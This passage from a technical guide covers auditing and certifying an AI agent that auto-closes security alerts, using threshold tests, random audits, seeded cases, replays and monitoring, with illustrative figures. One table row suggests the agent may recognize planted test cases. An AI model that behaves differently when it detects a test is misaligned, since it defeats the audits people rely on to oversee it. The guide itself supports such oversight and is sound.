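| None | 9,000 | 10 | 0.19% | 0.22% | No |
| 0.80 | 8,000 | 4 | 0.11% | 0.14% | No |
| 0.90 | 7,000 | 2 | 0.09% | 0.12% | No |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.09% | Yes |

The agent may therefore close about 50,000 items a month instead of 90,000. People have to review the other 40,000, which takes about 6,700 hours.

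### Why testing more thresholds takes stronger evidence

An unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck. If a team tested 59 thresholds, all just over the limit, and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 95% of the time. Real thresholds close many of the same items, so the chance is lower, but nobody knows by how much. Dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds tested, which is called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total risk at or below 5% however much the results overlap.

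The table shows how many labeled closures a threshold needs in order to pass if none of them is a miss.

| Candidates | Limit of 5% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 104 | 5,300 |
| 59 | 138 | 7,100 |
| 885 | 191 | 9,800 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the correction. The team decides the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the running example, the team starts with the strictest threshold, 0.95. It passes, as does 0.90, but 0.80 fails, so the agent may close 70,000 items. But if too few labeled items would be closed at the first threshold for it to pass, the procedure stops there and the agent may close nothing without review.

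### The intensive-care alarm study

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) applied Learn-then-Test to alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. The study used a public set of 5,037 hospital monitor alarms, and experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. A model estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine, and a policy then silences the alarm, keeps it or defers it for review. The limit applies to the share of silenced alarms that were genuine.

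The main test used the data set's official split into training and test alarms, with 59 candidate thresholds. With a limit of 5%, all three training runs produced an allowed threshold. On average, the policies silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones. The test set had only 137 genuine alarms, and each run silenced between one and three of them. For a run that silenced two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of genuine alarms silenced is 0.4% to 5.2%.

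They also divided the data in five other ways and trained three models on each division, for 15 runs in total. These runs show what happens without the correction:

| Rule for allowing a threshold | Runs that allowed one | Of these, within 5% on new alarms | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate is at most 5% | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound is at most 5%, no correction | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
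| Bound corrected for 59 candidates is at most 5% | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

A larger set of 885 candidate policies combined each of the 59 thresholds with one of 15 minimum levels for a second score, which estimated the reliability of the heart signals. When Syed and Yasaei chose a policy on one set of alarms and checked it on a separate set, only 1 of 15 runs passed, compared with 6 for the 59 simple thresholds and 7 for a list of 30. Adding the reliability score required more evidence without producing better policies. A list of three thresholds also passed in only one run, so a very short list can leave out the good ones.

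When the first set of alarms determined the number of candidates, 8 of 15 runs passed, one more than with the list of 30. This improvement is tentative because it is small and because Syed and Yasaei devised the rule after seeing the 885 candidates fail. They had 1,555 labeled alarms, and they estimate that every run would pass with about 4,000 for 885 candidates, or 2,000 for 59.

The guarantee assumes the alarms are independent, but the 5,037 alarms came from 2,260 recordings. A security team has the same problem when one attack raises many alerts. Resampling whole recordings instead of single alarms changed none of the study's decisions, though Syed and Yasaei call this only an approximate check.

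### A limit on wrong dismissals is not a limit on misses

With the 885 candidates, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of silenced genuine alarms from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, so the miss rate rose from 2.4% to 16%. (Each of the 1,441 genuine alarms counts three times, because it was a test case in one of the five divisions and each division had three models.) At the higher limit, the policies silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 6.8% were genuine, well within 10%. Part of the increase in misses arose because four of the 15 runs had no allowed policy at 5% and silenced nothing.

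Breast screening shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 Norwegian participants. If an AI system had closed the 55.4% of exams with the lowest scores, it would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening detected. Closing 70.8% would have missed 21. The wrong-dismissal rate would have risen only from 0.027% to 0.030%, but the number of missed cancers would have risen by 40%. Hospitals have begun to test such closure on patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, about two-thirds of exams in a Spanish study of 31,301 women were not read by radiologists.

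The average miss rate can also be low when the rate is much higher among the dismissals the agent is least confident about. In the running example, dismissals with a confidence below 0.80 are one in nine of the total but include six of the ten misses that the audits found.

A limit on wrong dismissals as a share of all items is weaker still. In the running example, only 0.5% of items are real problems, so the script that dismisses everything would meet a limit of 0.5%. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) points out that a system can also meet such a limit by never acting, and therefore adds a requirement for a minimum share of automated decisions.

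The team can limit the miss rate directly by testing thresholds only on real problems. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites a method that sets the threshold from the ranked scores of one class of held-out cases. For example, a team with 200 confirmed real problems could set the threshold so that the agent dismisses at most 12. If the true miss rate were above 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer dismissals would be less than 5%. But the 200 cases must resemble the real problems in the queue, including those that nobody has caught.

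Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, adjust the threshold continuously instead. People review every decision below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. An error found in a random check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many unseen ones, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of the agent's errors that escape review settles at the target, with no assumptions about the data. The guaranteed deviation from the target is at most

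(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ share checked at random) ÷ number of errors

This method is slow when errors are rare. With 1% random checks and 100 wrong dismissals a month, the second term alone allows a deviation of 8 percentage points after a year. The method also assumes reviewers never make mistakes.

### Types of item that exceed the limit

An overall limit doesn't protect every group. About 6% of the intensive-care alarms lacked a usable pulse signal. Under the 5% limit, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms in this group (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of the 6,133 (2.9%) silenced when all signals were present.

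Adding a separate error limit for a difficult group can reduce a system's sensitivity. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested a system that confirms from surgical video that a surgeon has exposed the right anatomy. False confirmations averaged about 10%, as intended, but reached 17–21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Requiring the system to meet the limit on those videos too reduced one model's timely sensitivity from 33% to 11%.

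Barring the agent from closing such items at all often takes less effort. In Canale's pipeline, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more bypasses the model and goes to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if its confidence is at least 0.9. These rules and a direct route for rare, severe signals sent 102 of 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Elastic recommends starting with automatic closing switched off, comparing the agent's verdicts with analysts' decisions, and then enabling it for one detection rule at a time. A team can also require positive evidence that an item is harmless before the agent closes it, as AIDA does.

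### A monthly plan with 2,000 reviews

Suppose the company in the running example can't spare 6,700 hours, so the agent keeps closing all 90,000 items for now. The team has 2,000 reviews a month, or about 333 hours, to measure the result.

| Use | Reviews | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of all dismissals | 1,000 | Include kinds of problem that nobody expects |
| Extra audit of the 9,000 suspicious dismissals | 750 | Find more misses and make the estimate more precise |
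| Seeded cases | 100 | Notice changes quickly |
| Known problems in the reviewers' batches | 50 | Measure the reviewers' sensitivity |
| Second checks of flagged items | 100 | Remove false flags |

About 100 of the randomly chosen dismissals will belong to the suspicious group, so reviewers will judge 850 suspicious dismissals and 900 others. The table shows plausible results for one month. Reviewers recognized 45 of the 50 known problems, so the audit figures are divided by 0.9.

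| Source | Result | Estimated missed problems | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit alone | 1 miss in 1,000 | 100 | 470 |
| Both audits, weighted | 8 in 850 suspicious, 0 in 900 others | 94 | 550 |
| Seeded cases | 20 of 100 dismissed | 100 | 150 |
| Later outcomes, from an earlier month | 40 surfaced out of an expected 40% | 100 | 120 |

The weighted estimate has about half the standard error of the random audit alone. Its upper bound is no lower, because the bound depends mostly on the ordinary dismissals, and reviewers checked only 900 of those. The bounds from seeded cases and later outcomes are much tighter, but the first holds only if seeded cases are as hard as natural ones, and the second only if every miss eventually surfaces. After a year of the same plan, the standard error of the weighted estimate would fall to roughly 15 missed problems a month.

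### When the methods disagree

The team should first check whether chance could explain the difference. If the agent misses 100 problems a month, a random audit of 1,000 dismissals will still find three or more of them about one month in ten, and the team would then estimate that the agent had missed 270 or more. The audit would find five or more only about once in 200 months.

Suppose the agent dismisses only 10% of seeded cases, which suggests 44 missed problems a month, but nine months of random audits find 27 misses in 9,000 dismissals, which suggests 270 a month. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The team shouldn't average the two figures, because at least one method must be measuring the wrong thing. The audits don't depend on how realistic the seeded cases are, so the team should assume a recall of about 60%, not 90%, and find out why the seeded cases were easier.

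| Disagreement | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases suggest far fewer misses than audits | Planted cases are too easy, or the agent recognizes them | Use the audit estimate, and plant cases that resemble the audited misses |
| Seeded cases suggest far more misses than audits | Planted cases lack matching evidence, or reviewers overlook problems | Check the planted evidence and the reviewers' sensitivity |
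| Random audits keep finding misses among ordinary dismissals | The second score is out of date | Update the score and audit more ordinary dismissals |
| Later outcomes reveal a type that audits never found | The type is new or hard for reviewers to recognize | Send that type to analysts |
| Replays look good, but live seeded results get worse | A tool or data source is failing in the live system | Look for failed and empty searches |

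Until the team knows the cause, it should base the agent's permissions on the higher credible estimate.

### Which changes call for a new replay

A new model needs a new replay, but smaller changes can matter as much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes made within about six weeks. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

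For a triage agent, the team should run a new replay after a change to any of the following:

- the model, its reasoning setting or its time limit
- the prompt or closing threshold
- the tools, logs or case history that the agent can search
- the detection rules and filters that determine which items it receives

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a system's behavior can change when someone updates the documents it searches, even if the code stays the same.

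*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and measuring how often the old and new versions disagree. Using the same cases for both versions makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the team replays 500 real problems and the new version decides 20 of them differently, dismissing 17 that the old one caught and catching 3 that it dismissed. The miss rate rises by 2.8 percentage points, too small a change to detect reliably with two separate samples of 500. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.3% of the time. The team should also run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

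A model's behavior can change without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Random variation could explain a single failure, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. A small weekly replay could reveal such a problem even when the team has changed nothing.

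### How long a doubled miss rate stays hidden

Replays can't detect a change in the attacks, so the team also needs live monitoring. Suppose the miss rate in the running example doubles from 20% to 40%, and each monthly check gives a false alarm in 2–3% of normal months.

| Monthly check | Misses expected before and after | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
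| Random audit of 1,000 | 1.1 and 2.2 | 4 or more | 18% | 5.4 months |
| Audit of 850 suspicious dismissals | 7.6 and 15.1 | 14 or more | 65% | 1.5 months |
| 100 seeded cases | 20 and 40 | 29 or more | 99% | 1 month |

If the team relied on the random audit, the agent would miss about 540 extra problems, on average, before the audit raised an alarm. But the faster checks can fail to detect an increase in misses. The suspicious group won't show the increase if the second score fails to flag the new misses, and seeded cases won't show it if the new misses come from a kind of attack that nobody planted.

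Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. With a 2.6% chance each month, the random audit would give at least one false alarm in about one year out of four. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sequential test that controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period using few human labels. No settled standard exists for any of this. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

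### Cases used for tuning can no longer measure

As with planted cases, engineers can no longer use the misses from an audit to measure the agent's miss rate once they have used them to change the prompt.

Learn-then-Test lets a team choose among thresholds using the same data that certifies them, but only if the team listed the thresholds beforehand and held each one to a stricter standard of evidence. It can't correct for a prompt that engineers rewrote after reading the cases, because nobody can count all the versions they might have written.

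A monthly audit is an easy solution. The team records the month's estimate before giving the misses to the engineers, then measures the revised agent only on dismissals from later months.

### A model report

The monthly report below shows the missed problems next to the work saved. The 100 seeded cases have the same mix of types as the natural problems.

| | November |
|---|---|
| Items received | 100,000 |
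| Items closed by the agent | 90,000 |
| Staff hours saved, after 333 hours of checking | 14,667 |
| Real problems confirmed | 400 |
| Estimated missed problems | 94 from audits (upper bound 550), 100 from seeded cases |
| Estimated recall | 81% (lower bound 42%) |
| Wrong-dismissal rate | 0.10%; the team has not shown that it is within the 0.1% limit |
| Seeded cases missed | Phishing 6 of 60, stolen accounts 9 of 30, insiders 5 of 10 |
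| Reviewers' sensitivity | 45 of 50 known problems |
| Changes | Rejected a new prompt that dismissed 17 more known problems and caught 3 more |
| Not covered | Attacks that raised no alert, types with no seeded cases |
| Decision | From December, items with a confidence below 0.80 go to analysts |

The decision adds about 10,000 reviews a month, or 1,700 hours of work. Judging by the pooled audits, those items contain about 60 of the 100 missed problems. That is roughly 28 hours per problem, far below the 167 hours the company is willing to spend.
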